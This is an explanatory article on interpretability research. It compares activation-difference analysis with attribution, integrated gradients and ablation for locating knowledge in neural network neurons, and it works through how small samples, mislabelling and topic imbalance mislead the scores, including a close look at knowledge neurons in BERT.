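# Activation-difference analysis: finding where a neural network holds knowledge, and how noisy data misleads it

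## How the method works and what it is compared with

Activation-difference analysis finds which units in a neural network respond to a particular kind of knowledge. A researcher runs the network on two sets of inputs, one that requires the knowledge and one that does not, and looks for the units whose average activity differs most between the two. The technique belongs to interpretability research, which tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts as well as its answers. Neuroscientists use the same design on people. They compare a person's brain activity while reading sentences and while reading lists of non-words, and treat the regions that differ as language regions.

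Activation-difference analysis is attractive because it takes little computation. A network computes its activations on every run, so the method needs only one ordinary run per input and some averaging. Other methods measure or estimate what each unit contributes to the output, which takes more computation, in the worst case many thousands of times more. However, activation-difference analysis measures only a unit's activity, which is a different quantity from its influence on the answer.

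### What a neuron does

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token position. This list, called the residual stream, holds the running state of the computation. It has 768 entries in BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018, and several thousand in larger models. The state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a feed-forward network (MLP) processes each position separately. The hidden units of this feed-forward network are called neurons.

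Each neuron j has a list of input weights k_j and an output vector v_j, both as long as the running state x. It first computes its activation:

a_j = σ(k_j · x + bias_j)

The dot product k_j · x is large when the running state lines up with the input weights. The function σ, often GELU, passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to about zero. The neuron then adds a_j × v_j to the running state, so an activation of 3 adds three times the output vector and an activation of 0 adds nothing. The feed-forward network's output is the sum of these contributions, which is how Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) write it in *NEAT*.

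*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gives the best-known interpretation of this arithmetic. The input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, the output vector is the content stored under that key, and the activation is the coefficient that sets how much of the content enters the running state. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) keeps this interpretation but uses the term "output vector" rather than "value", because attention already has keys and values.

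BERT-base has 36,864 neurons to search (12 layers of 3,072), and a single layer of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, has 14,336.

An activation therefore determines how much of v_j is added to the running state. The effect on the answer also depends on the direction of v_j and on every later layer, so two neurons with identical activations can have completely different effects.

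### The steps

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland as an example. An activation-difference analysis of this fact would go like this.

1. Choose a target set and a control set. The target set calls for the knowledge, so it might hold "The capital of Ireland is" in a dozen wordings. The control set should be alike in everything else. Questions about Ireland's longest river, in sentences of the same length and form, would be a fair attempt.
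2. Choose the token position at which to look, usually the one where the network produces its answer.
3. Run the network on every input and record each neuron's activation at that position.
4. For each neuron, compute the activation difference: d_j = (mean of a_j over the target set) − (mean of a_j over the control set).
5. Divide d_j by a measure of the neuron's spread, if a standardised score seems preferable.
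6. Rank the neurons by score and keep the top k. These are the candidate neurons.
7. Change the candidates' activations and see whether the answer changes.

Steps 1 to 6 do not involve the network's output. A researcher who stops at step 6 has a list of neurons whose activity correlates with the topic, but no evidence about what those neurons do.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) describes a nearly pure form of the method, called Probeless. It averages the representations of all words with one grammatical value, such as past tense, does the same for another value, subtracts one average from the other, and ranks the units by the absolute size of the difference. These units are the 768 coordinates of a word's representation, not the hidden neurons of a feed-forward network.

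The choice of token position can determine the result. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on one token of a 20-token sentence and 0 on the rest. Its average over the sentence is 0.2, and many irrelevant neurons will have a higher average. Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring activations only at the blank that BERT has to fill. Antverg and Belinkov measure them at the word whose grammar they are studying. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) uses the last token of the sentence.

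A neuron whose activation falls on the target set may matter as much as one whose activation rises, so Probeless sorts neurons by absolute difference. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* instead takes the absolute value of every activation before comparing the two sets. This procedure misses a unit that sits at −2 on ungrammatical sentences and +2 on grammatical ones, because the raw difference is 4 but the difference in magnitude is zero. The units in that study are entries of the residual stream, which can be positive or negative. With GELU neurons, whose activations hardly go below zero, the two procedures give nearly the same answer.

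That study also standardises. Its score is the Welch t-statistic, and it keeps the top 1% of units:

t_j = d_j / √(var_target / n_target + var_control / n_control)

Here var is the variance of the activation within a set and n is the number of inputs in it. The raw score favours neurons whose activations are generally large and variable, while the standardised score favours neurons that shift consistently, however small the shift. For example, suppose one neuron has a difference of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 in both sets, and another has a difference of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The raw score ranks the first neuron higher, but with 100 inputs in each set the t-statistics are about 3.5 and 14, so the standardised score ranks the second higher. Errors in the data also affect the two scores differently. Like the raw score, the standardised score does not measure how much a neuron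 influences the output.

### Methods that look at the output

The rival methods start with a number M that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability the network assigns to "Dublin". They then estimate how much of M is due to each neuron.

Ablation answers by experiment. The researcher replaces the neuron's activation a_j with a baseline value b_j, lets all later layers recompute, and records the change:

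E_j = M(a_j) − M(b_j)

The baseline can be zero, as when Dai and colleagues suppress neurons. It can also be the neuron's average activation over a wide range of text, or its activation on a matched control prompt. Using a control prompt is usually called activation patching. In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) treat activation patching as the ground truth that methods needing less compute are meant to approximate.

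Gradient attribution is one such approximation. The gradient g_j = ∂M/∂a_j is the neuron's sensitivity, the rate at which M changes per unit of activation, and one backward pass through the network yields it for all neurons at once. If M were a straight line as a function of a_j, the effect of the replacement would be exactly

A_j = g_j × (a_j − b_j)

and this product is the attribution score. In general it is the first term of a Taylor expansion.

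Now let b_j be the activation on a matched control prompt. The bracket is then the activation difference for that pair of prompts, which I will write δ_j for the moment of the derivation, and averaging the attribution over all pairs gives

mean(g_j × δ_j) = mean(g_j) × d_j + cov(g_j, δ_j)

The average attribution is the activation difference times the neuron's average sensitivity, plus a correction for prompts on which the two rise together. Ranking by d_j alone would give the same order only if every neuron had the same sensitivity and the correction vanished, and there is no reason to expect either in a trained network. (Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair before averaging, so that a neuron which helps on some prompts and hurts on others does not cancel itself out.)

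Three neurons are enough to see the consequence. The sensitivities in this invented example are changes in M per unit of activation.

| Neuron | Activation difference | Sensitivity | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| C | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the neurons by activation difference gives the order A, C, B, while ranking them by attribution gives A, B, C. Neuron C comes second by difference but has no effect on the answer. This can easily happen, because its output vector may point in a direction that no later weights use, or that affects only some other part of the output, such as punctuation. A researcher who keeps the top two neurons by difference therefore keeps C and discards B.

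Sensitivity alone would produce yet another order, with B first. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, explain when each ranking is useful. Gradients point to the units that could change the output most if someone pushed on them, which is what steering requires. Attribution points to the units that did contribute on the prompts at hand, because it also requires the unit to be active. They add that the units with the largest activation differences need not cause the behaviour. (Their units are latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to re-express the activations, but the argument carries over to neurons.)

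The choice of attribution score can change a published conclusion. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used gradient times activation to find neurons selective for Chinese and for English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but ablating the English-selective neurons did not reliably hurt English more than Chinese. The asymmetry reversed under a different attribution score.

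### When the straight line is wrong

Gradient attribution fails when M is nonlinear between b_j and a_j. Suppose raising a neuron's activation from 0 to 1 increases the probability of the right answer from 10% to 99%, and raising it further changes nothing. At an activation of 3, the gradient is close to zero, so the attribution is also close to zero, even though ablating the neuron by setting it to 0 would lower the probability to 10%.

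Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along the way from the baseline to the actual activation:

IG_j = (a_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ g_j(b_j + α(a_j − b_j)) dα

Dai and colleagues start from b_j = 0 and approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps. If only neuron j moves along the path, then by the fundamental theorem of calculus IG_j equals M(a_j) − M(b_j), the ablation effect, so the method has no advantage over ablating the neuron. Scaling all neurons of a layer together takes less compute, because each backward pass serves the whole layer. The scores then add up to the effect of moving the entire layer, but a single neuron's score may differ from the effect of ablating it alone.

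The practical effect of the straight-line error is less settled than the formulas suggest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the layers after the patched unit. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it, so corrections based only on the neuron itself do not work. Kramár and colleagues found that neurons can also be missed when their direct effect on the output and their indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either one can then reduce the estimate to almost nothing.

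But gradient attribution's total error can be small for individual feed-forward neurons. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B on three language tasks and compared the results with gradient attribution. Gradient attribution's errors summed to between 1.4% and 1.8% of the summed effects. A small total can hide a few large errors, but this result makes gradient attribution a serious competitor to activation difference and more than a rough substitute for ablation.

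### What each method costs

Consider 200 prompts and a network with 100,000 neurons, arranged in 20 layers of 5,000.

| Method | Passes through the network |
|---|---|
| Activation difference | 200 forward |
| Gradient attribution | 200 forward and 200 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps, all layers together | 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps, one layer at a time | 80,000 forward and 80,000 backward |
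| Ablating neurons one by one | 20 million forward |

All layers can share the same interpolation steps if the interpolation runs between a control input and a target input, as in the variant that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses. With matched pairs, gradient attribution takes slightly less compute than the table shows, because Kramár and colleagues' method needs two forward passes and only one backward pass per pair.

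Activation difference takes 100,000 times less computation than exhaustive ablation, but only about three times less than gradient attribution, because a backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. It also needs less memory than gradient attribution, since a backward pass has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass. Finally, it does not require anyone to reduce the behaviour to a single number M, which helps when the knowledge shows up in long free-form answers, where no one token is the right one.

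In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B, gradient attribution for all 14,336 neurons of a layer took about 0.3 seconds per prompt, while patching them all took 53 to 125 seconds. Integrated gradients, applied one neuron at a time, took 73 to 147 seconds for only 256 selected neurons. For models of eight billion parameters and more, Zhang and Wang put the computing time for integrated gradients at about 25 GPU-days per task. The method is practical on a small model such as BERT, where Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts for each.

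Exhaustive ablation takes even more computation if a neuron at each token position is treated as a separate unit, as Kramár and colleagues do. A prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, then has 2.7 billion units. Kavuri and colleagues reduce the computation by averaging all examples of a concept into a single vector and ablating each neuron once on that vector, which would reduce the 20 million passes to 100,000. But they send the altered layer output straight to the final prediction step, so the measurement leaves out what later layers would have done with it.

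The sensible compromise is to rank the neurons with a method that takes little compute, then ablate only the top candidates. Testing 100 candidates one at a time on 200 prompts takes 20,000 forward passes, a thousandth of the number needed to test every neuron. Kramár and colleagues point out that such a procedure can catch neurons wrongly included on the shortlist but not those wrongly left off. Ablation would rule out neuron C after a few wasted runs, but neuron B, with its difference of 0.1, would never be tested.

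### Three things a localisation can claim

"This neuron holds the knowledge" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the neuron carries the information, meaning that its activity differs depending on whether the input calls for the knowledge. An activation difference that also appears on new inputs supports this claim directly, provided that the two sets of inputs differ in nothing else. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, supports the same claim but not a stronger one.

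A stronger claim is that the network uses the neuron, so that changing its activation changes the answer. Antverg and Belinkov distinguish encoded information from used information, and show that a ranking which does well on the first can do poorly on the second. Only an intervention can establish use, but a careless one can mislead. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises this objection to earlier work that identified "language" neurons by comparing sentences with lists of non-words, then set those neurons to zero. Zeroing a neuron can put the network in a state it never normally enters, and the damage may come from a few outlier neurons with unusually large activations, whether or not they are connected with language. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison is a minimum safeguard, but it does not fully answer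 the objection because random neurons will seldom be outliers. Setting neurons to their average activation disrupts the network less than setting them to zero.

The strongest claim is that the neuron is specific, meaning it is used for this knowledge and little else. To test this, the researcher has to measure what the intervention leaves unchanged. Antverg and Belinkov count an intervention on tense as a success only if the tense changes and the verb stays the same, as when "makes" becomes "made" rather than "prepared".

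Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested both of the stronger claims on units selected by contrast. In 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, they looked for units behind mathematics and behind theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. Ablating units with low activation sometimes hurt performance more than ablating highly active ones, which counts against the claim that the models use the selected units. Ablating units from the mathematics contrast also often hurt theory-of-mind performance more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind contrast.

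## A constructed example: what noise and mismatch do to the scores

The units that Jamaa and colleagues selected by activation difference often failed the ablation test. We can't easily tell how much of this failure came from the data, because nobody knows in advance which units of a trained model hold its mathematical knowledge. In an invented network, we know which units hold the knowledge, so we can count the mistakes that bad data alone causes.

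The network has 50 "real" neurons, whose average activation is one standard deviation (s) higher on target inputs than on control inputs. Another 100,000 neurons are unrelated to the knowledge and have the same average on both sets. This is a realistic size, since GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*). Within each set, every neuron's activation follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, independently of all other neurons. Although a shift of one s is sizeable, a real neuron is more active on a random target input than on a random control input only 76% of the time. The real neurons also influence the network's answer, so every mistake below comes from the data.

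### Small samples

A measured activation difference is the true difference plus sampling error. With n inputs in each set, the typical size of that error, called the standard error, is

SE = s × √(1/n + 1/n) = s × √(2/n)

Suppose the researcher keeps every neuron whose difference exceeds 3.29 standard errors in either direction. If the noise follows a bell curve, it exceeds this cut-off about once in 1,000 times, so about 100 of the 100,000 unrelated neurons pass. More data does not change this number, because the cut-off shrinks by the same factor as the noise.

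More data does help detect the real neurons. With 8 inputs per set, the standard error is 0.5s, so a real neuron's true difference of s is only 2 standard errors, and the neuron passes only if sampling error adds at least another 1.29. The chance of that is about 10%, so about 5 of the 50 real neurons pass. With 100 inputs per set, the true difference is 7.07 standard errors, and a real neuron almost always passes.

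| Inputs per set | Standard error | Cut-off | Real neurons kept | Unrelated neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50s | 1.65s | 5 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.32s | 1.04s | 22 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.20s | 0.66s | 48 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.14s | 0.47s | 50 | 100 |

Keeping a fixed number of top neurons does not fix the problem of a small sample. With 8 inputs per set, about 47 of the top 50 neurons are unrelated, and the largest difference an unrelated neuron shows by chance is roughly 2.2s, more than twice the true difference of a related neuron.

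These figures also make the small sample look better than it is, because they are calculated as if the researcher knows s. If the researcher estimates s from the same 16 activations, some neurons will look less variable than they are. About 540 unrelated neurons then pass the cut-off of 3.29 standard errors, and the cut-off has to rise to 4.14 to bring that number back to 100.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) produced false positives of this kind in a version of BERT with random weights. It ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network, then correlated summary directions of each layer (not single neurons) with whether the review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance test, although the network had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scan found "responses" to photographs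 of people.

The usual correction is to make the cut-off stricter as the number of tests grows. *TopoLM* (2024), which looks for language units using 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, sets the cut-off so that false positives should make up at most about 5% of the units it keeps. In the invented network with 100 inputs per set, the same rule would put the cut-off near 4.2 standard errors and keep all 50 real neurons, along with two or three unrelated ones. A stricter rule, which allows only a 5% chance of any false positive, puts the cut-off at 5.03 and keeps 49 real neurons. With 8 inputs per set, the stricter rule would usually keep nothing, because correction can remove false positives but can't reveal real neurons that the sample is too small to detect.

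Adding inputs to only one set also reduces the error only up to a limit. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a difference vector falls as 1/N as the number N of random control examples grows. But they held the examples of the concept fixed, and adding controls does not remove the error from a small target set. With 8 targets and unlimited controls, the standard error in the invented network is still 0.35s, and 16 of the 50 real neurons pass.

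Rankings in real models can be steadier than this. *RACE* (2026) scores neurons by functional consistency rather than activation difference. It compared the top 1% of feed-forward neurons from a sample of programming problems with the top 1% from all 378 problems. The overlap (neurons on both lists divided by neurons on either) was 0.58 with 10 problems and 0.82 with 100. The smaller samples were part of the full set, which raises the overlap somewhat. The overlap is probably also higher because the strongest neurons in a real model shift by much more than one s.

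### Mislabelled inputs

Now suppose that some inputs end up in the wrong set. Let a be the share of the target set that really consists of controls, and b the share of the control set that really consists of targets. Write T for a neuron's true average on targets and C for its true average on controls. If the misfiled inputs are typical of the kind they belong to, the expected averages of the two sets are

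target set: (1 − a) × T + a × C

control set: b × T + (1 − b) × C

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

expected difference = (1 − a − b) × (T − C)

Mislabelling therefore multiplies the true difference by 1 − a − b. With 20% of each set misfiled, 60% of the difference remains.

The two mixtures come from research on classifiers trained with wrong labels. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) uses them to show how mislabelling affects another common score, the AUC, which is the probability that a random target scores higher than a random control. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and mislabelling multiplies every AUC's distance from 0.5 by the same factor, 1 − a − b. A real neuron in the invented network has an AUC of 0.76, which falls to 0.66 when 20% of each set is wrong. Ranking neurons by AUC is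 therefore neither especially robust nor especially vulnerable to mislabelling.

Misfiling multiplies every neuron's expected difference by the same factor. If one neuron has a true difference of 3s and another of 1s, then with 30% of both sets misfiled their expected differences are 1.2s and 0.4s, and the first still ranks above the second. The expected difference for unrelated neurons stays at zero. With unlimited data, the researcher would get the same ranking as from clean labels.

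Mislabelling does harm because it shrinks the differences without shrinking the sampling error. The table below gives the expected results with 100 inputs per set, if each input has the stated chance of being in the wrong set. The third column uses the fixed cut-off of 0.47s. In the last column the researcher estimates each neuron's spread from the mislabelled data, as the Welch t-statistic does.

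| Misfiled in both sets | Expected difference | Real neurons kept, fixed cut-off | Real neurons kept, estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0s | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.8s | 49 | 49 |
| 20% | 0.6s | 41 | 37 |
| 30% | 0.4s | 17 | 12 |
| 40% | 0.2s | 2 | 1 |

An error rate of 10% removes almost none of the real neurons from the list, because they started far above the cut-off. Between 20% and 30%, most of them fall below it. This is hard for the researcher to notice, because about 100 unrelated neurons pass at every error rate, and a list of 102 candidates does not look much worse than a list of 150.

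The standardised score does worse because mislabelling also increases a real neuron's apparent spread. Each set now mixes inputs on which the neuron is typically high with inputs on which it is typically low. With 30% of inputs mislabelled, the variance rises by 21% for a neuron that shifts by s and nearly triples for one that shifts by 3s. The ranking stays the same, but the best neurons lose most of their lead. The second neuron's raw difference is three times the first's, while its standardised score is only about twice as high.

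If noise shrinks every difference by the same factor, more data can make up for it. Restoring the original ratio of difference to standard error takes 1/(1 − a − b)² times as many inputs, or slightly more because of the extra spread. If 100 clean inputs per set were enough, about 625 are needed when 30% of each set is misfiled, and about 2,500 when 40% is. When a + b reaches 1, the two sets have the same composition and no amount of data helps. Above 1, every difference changes sign. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013), which provides the framework that Menon and colleagues use, therefore requires that most labels be correct on average.

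Because a and b are shares of the finished sets, either can be much larger than the labeller's error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 inputs call for the knowledge, and a labeller gets 10% of each kind wrong. The target set then receives 90 true targets and 90 controls, so a is 50%. The control set receives 810 controls and 10 targets, so b is about 1%. These errors cut the activation difference by about half. If instead the target set is clean and the controls are ordinary text, 5% of which happens to call for the knowledge, 95% of the difference remains.

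Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) observed this uniform shrinkage in language models in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. Swapped labels shortened the difference vector but barely changed its direction.

All of this assumes that the misfiled inputs are typical of their kind. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) deals with labels whose chance of being wrong depends on the input. With such labels, the ranking can change. Suppose half of all targets and half of all controls come from travel writing. The labeller misfiles 20 of 100 targets, all from travel writing, and 20 of 100 controls, none from travel writing. The target set now contains 30% travel writing and the control set 70%. A neuron that responds to travel writing by 1.5s and has nothing to do with the knowledge gets an expected difference of −0.6s. The real neurons'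 expected difference, shrunk by the factor 0.6, is +0.6s, so a researcher who ranks by absolute difference can no longer tell them apart.

### A topic that differs between the sets

The same confusion can arise with every label correct. Let travel writing make up 90% of the target set and 10% of the control set, and add 500 neurons to the network whose activation is higher by 1.5s on travel writing. Their expected difference is their response times the gap between the two shares:

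1.5s × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.2s

The real neurons have 1.0s, so the topic neurons rank above them on average. No correction for sampling error will reverse that order, because sampling error did not cause it.

With 8 inputs per set, about 104 of the 500 topic neurons pass the cut-off. With 100 per set, nearly all of them do, and the list contains 500 topic neurons, 100 unrelated ones and 50 real ones. The ranking is worse than the list, because a random topic neuron outranks a random real one 83% of the time. There are also ten times as many topic neurons as real ones, so topic neurons fill almost all of the top 50. With 1,000 inputs per set, a random topic neuron outranks a random real one 99.9% of the time.

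Larger samples also make the analysis sensitive to smaller imbalances. With 100 inputs per set, nearly half of the topic neurons pass when the topic split is 65% against 35%, while with 1,000 per set, a split of 55% against 45% is enough. A researcher who collects more data to overcome mislabelling therefore also needs to match the sets more carefully. Imbalance affects real networks too. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) let one topic fill about 90% of the examples, and the score of a steering vector built from averages fell by 46%.

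A researcher who knows which inputs are travel writing can compare targets with controls inside travel writing, do the same outside it, and average the two differences. The expected difference of the topic neurons is then zero. The result is less precise because each comparison has only 10 inputs on one side. The standard error rises from 0.14s to 0.24s, as if each set had only 36 inputs, and about 41 of the 50 real neurons pass. The correction is worth this loss of precision, but it works only for differences that someone has thought of.

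### Repeating the analysis on a second half

A common check is to split the data in two, run the analysis on each half and keep only the neurons that pass both times. In the invented network, each half has 50 inputs per set. A real neuron has a 95.6% chance of passing one half and a 91.5% chance of passing both, so about 46 of the 50 real neurons are kept. An unrelated neuron has a one in a million chance of passing both, so the expected number kept by mistake is 0.1. This filters out noise about as well as the strict cut-off of 5.03 standard errors on the full data, and it relies less on the exact shape of the noise far from the average.

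But about 493 of the 500 topic neurons also pass in both halves. Both halves contain the same imbalance, so the topic neurons replicate too, slightly more reliably than the real ones because their difference is larger. Passing twice shows that a neuron responds to something that differs between the sets, which may not be the knowledge.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, ran a split-half check on seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they had 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They selected the top 1% of units using 500 pairs, then again using the other 500. Averaged over the models, the two lists overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. They then repeated the procedure using only grammatical sentences, with a random half labeled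 "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to 1.03%, about what two random lists of that length would share.

The high overlaps make sampling error an implausible explanation. The lists are also unlikely to be simply collections of units with unusually large or variable activations, because those units would have turned up again in the control with random labels. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also take the control as evidence against effects of the templates used to build the sentences, but this inference is weaker. Random labels spread any feature of the sentences evenly over both sets, so the control cannot reveal a feature that correlates with ungrammaticality in the real data. There is better evidence against template effects: the sentences in each pair differ as little as possible, and the selected units overlap significantly with those selected on other collections of sentences, built in other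 ways.

### Where real networks depart from the example

The arithmetic assumed bell-shaped noise. Gurnee and colleagues found that most neurons in their GPT2 models follow a bell curve, but they measured this before the activation function, which flattens the negative half. The exceptions were the 1% to 5% of neurons that have a close counterpart in separately trained copies of the model. These are usually negative and occasionally very positive, and researchers hope to find them because they tend to have clear interpretations. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that activations inside the feed-forward layers of Llama-3-8B have a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The assumption fits the residual stream better. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) measured its kurtosis, which indicates how heavy the tails are, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*.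 Its entries in Llama-3.2-3B had an average kurtosis of 3.2 to 4.0 on inputs of one category, compared with 3 for a bell curve.

Averages over many inputs approach a bell curve however the individual activations are distributed, but neurons that rarely fire need more inputs to get close to one. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on 1% of all inputs, targets and controls alike, and 0 on the rest. With 8 inputs per set, two chance firings in the same set are enough for it to pass the cut-off, and it passes about 0.5% of the time. With 100 inputs per set, it still passes about 0.3% of the time. A bell curve would give 0.1%. If all 100,000 unrelated neurons behaved like this, 300 to 500 would pass.

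The assumption of equal spread matters mostly for the raw score. With 100 inputs per set, if 1,000 of the unrelated neurons varied five times as much as the others, about half of those 1,000 would exceed the cut-off of 0.47s. The standardised score avoids this but is more sensitive to mislabelling, as the table above shows.

Neurons in the same layer are not independent either, because they read the same running state. The expected number of false positives remains 100, but the number in any one analysis becomes much less predictable. If the unrelated neurons moved together in 1,000 groups of 100, more than a third of analyses would have no false positives and the rest would have 100, 200 or more. A group that passes together may look like a discovery.

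The most dangerous assumption, implicit in the standard error, is that the inputs are independent. Researchers often get to 100 inputs by writing ten versions of ten questions. If a neuron responds to the question and hardly at all to the wording, the sample effectively contains ten inputs, and the true standard error is 0.45s instead of 0.14s. A cut-off of 0.47s is then barely more than one standard error, and about 30,000 of the 100,000 unrelated neurons pass. Splitting the data at random does not expose the error, because versions of the same question end up in both halves. To expose it, the researcher has to keep all versions of a question in the same half.

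## Facts in BERT: raw activation against integrated gradients

Every real neuron in the invented network influenced the answer, so only bad data could produce a false localisation. Trained models also contain neurons that are very active but contribute nothing to a given answer. In a 2021 study of BERT, Dai and colleagues showed how badly such neurons can mislead. They introduced the term "knowledge neurons" for the few neurons that express a particular fact, and selected neurons by integrated gradients and, for comparison, by activation alone. Selecting by activation alone closely resembles activation-difference analysis but has no control set.

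### Selecting the neurons

A fact in this study has a subject (Ireland), a relation (capital) and an answer (Dublin). BERT predicts hidden words, so the researchers leave the answer blank and check whether BERT predicts it. Their prompts come from ParaRel, a collection of sentence templates written by experts. The dataset has 27,738 facts under 34 relations, and each relation has between eight and nine phrasings on average.

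The selection has three steps.

1. For each phrasing, compute every neuron's integrated-gradients score for the probability of the right answer.
2. Keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score for that phrasing.
3. Keep only the neurons that pass step 2 in more than a set share of the phrasings. The share starts at 70% and moves in steps of 5 points until the facts of a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

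Step 3 is there because a neuron may score highly on one sentence for its grammar or vocabulary. The phrasings vary in grammar and vocabulary but express the same fact, so a neuron that passes in most of them is more likely to be related to the fact.

For the baseline, Dai and colleagues used the neuron's activation as the score in step 1 and left the other steps as they were.

| | Integrated gradients | Raw activation |
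|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons in common, two facts of different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the right answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

Almost half of the neurons that raw activation selects for a fact (1.92 of 3.96) are also selected for a fact of a different relation. Ireland's capital and a footballer's birthplace, for example, would share about two of their four neurons. The shared neurons are probably highly active at almost any blank. Step 3 favours them instead of removing them, because a neuron that is always active passes in every phrasing. Integrated gradients gives such a neuron a low score if it does not affect the probability of "Dublin".

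The changes in probability are relative, so −29% means a probability of 50% falls to about 35%. Setting the baseline's neurons to zero would lower the same 50% to about 49%. For one relation, "developer", doing so raised the probability of the right answer.

This test favours integrated gradients, however, because that method's score estimates what setting the neuron to zero would do. A large drop confirms that the estimate was good, but not that the neurons hold the fact, because a neuron that only passes on information from earlier layers would cause the same drop.

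Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output vectors of about four knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's. BERT changed its answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%, compared with 4.7% and 0% when they edited random neurons. But random neurons are mostly inactive on any given prompt, so editing their output vectors hardly changes the running state. The experiment did not include neurons selected by raw activation, which would have been a harder comparison.

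The best evidence for specificity comes from erasing whole relations. For each of four relations, such as place of birth, the researchers set the output vectors of 20 frequently selected neurons to zero. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose 37–141% on the erased relation and only 1–10% on the others. This is stronger evidence that the neurons are specific to a relation than that they are specific to a single fact.

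### What a control set could remove

Dai and colleagues published averages that can be used to estimate the effect of subtraction, although they didn't rank neurons by activation difference. They collected web texts that mention both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. As controls, they used texts that mention the subject, in which they hid a random word, and texts chosen at random.

| Average activation | Neurons from integrated gradients | Neurons from raw activation |
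|---|---|---|
| Text with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Text with subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The baseline's neurons have about five times the raw activation of the integrated-gradients neurons. If we subtract the activation on subject-only texts, the difference is 0.466 for the integrated-gradients neurons, almost three times the baseline's 0.160. Subtraction would therefore have removed most of what misled the baseline. It might still not have selected the integrated-gradients neurons, because other neurons could have larger differences than either group. The figures seem to be values from before the activation function, since some published averages for single prompts are as low as −0.59 and GELU never goes below about −0.17.

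How much a control removes depends on what it shares with the target. If neurons shared by two facts are about equally active on both, controls from other relations would cancel about 1.9 of the baseline's 4 neurons, and controls from the same relation, such as "The capital of France is", would cancel about 2.9. Same-relation controls would leave neurons that respond to Ireland in general, which only a control about another property of Ireland could remove.

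Some neurons would show an activation difference whichever control is used, even though the knowledge doesn't come from them. One kind responds to the fact but has no effect on the answer, like neuron C in the first section. Another kind responds to the answer after earlier layers have already computed it. Both are more active when BERT recalls that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

### Eight scores on two larger models

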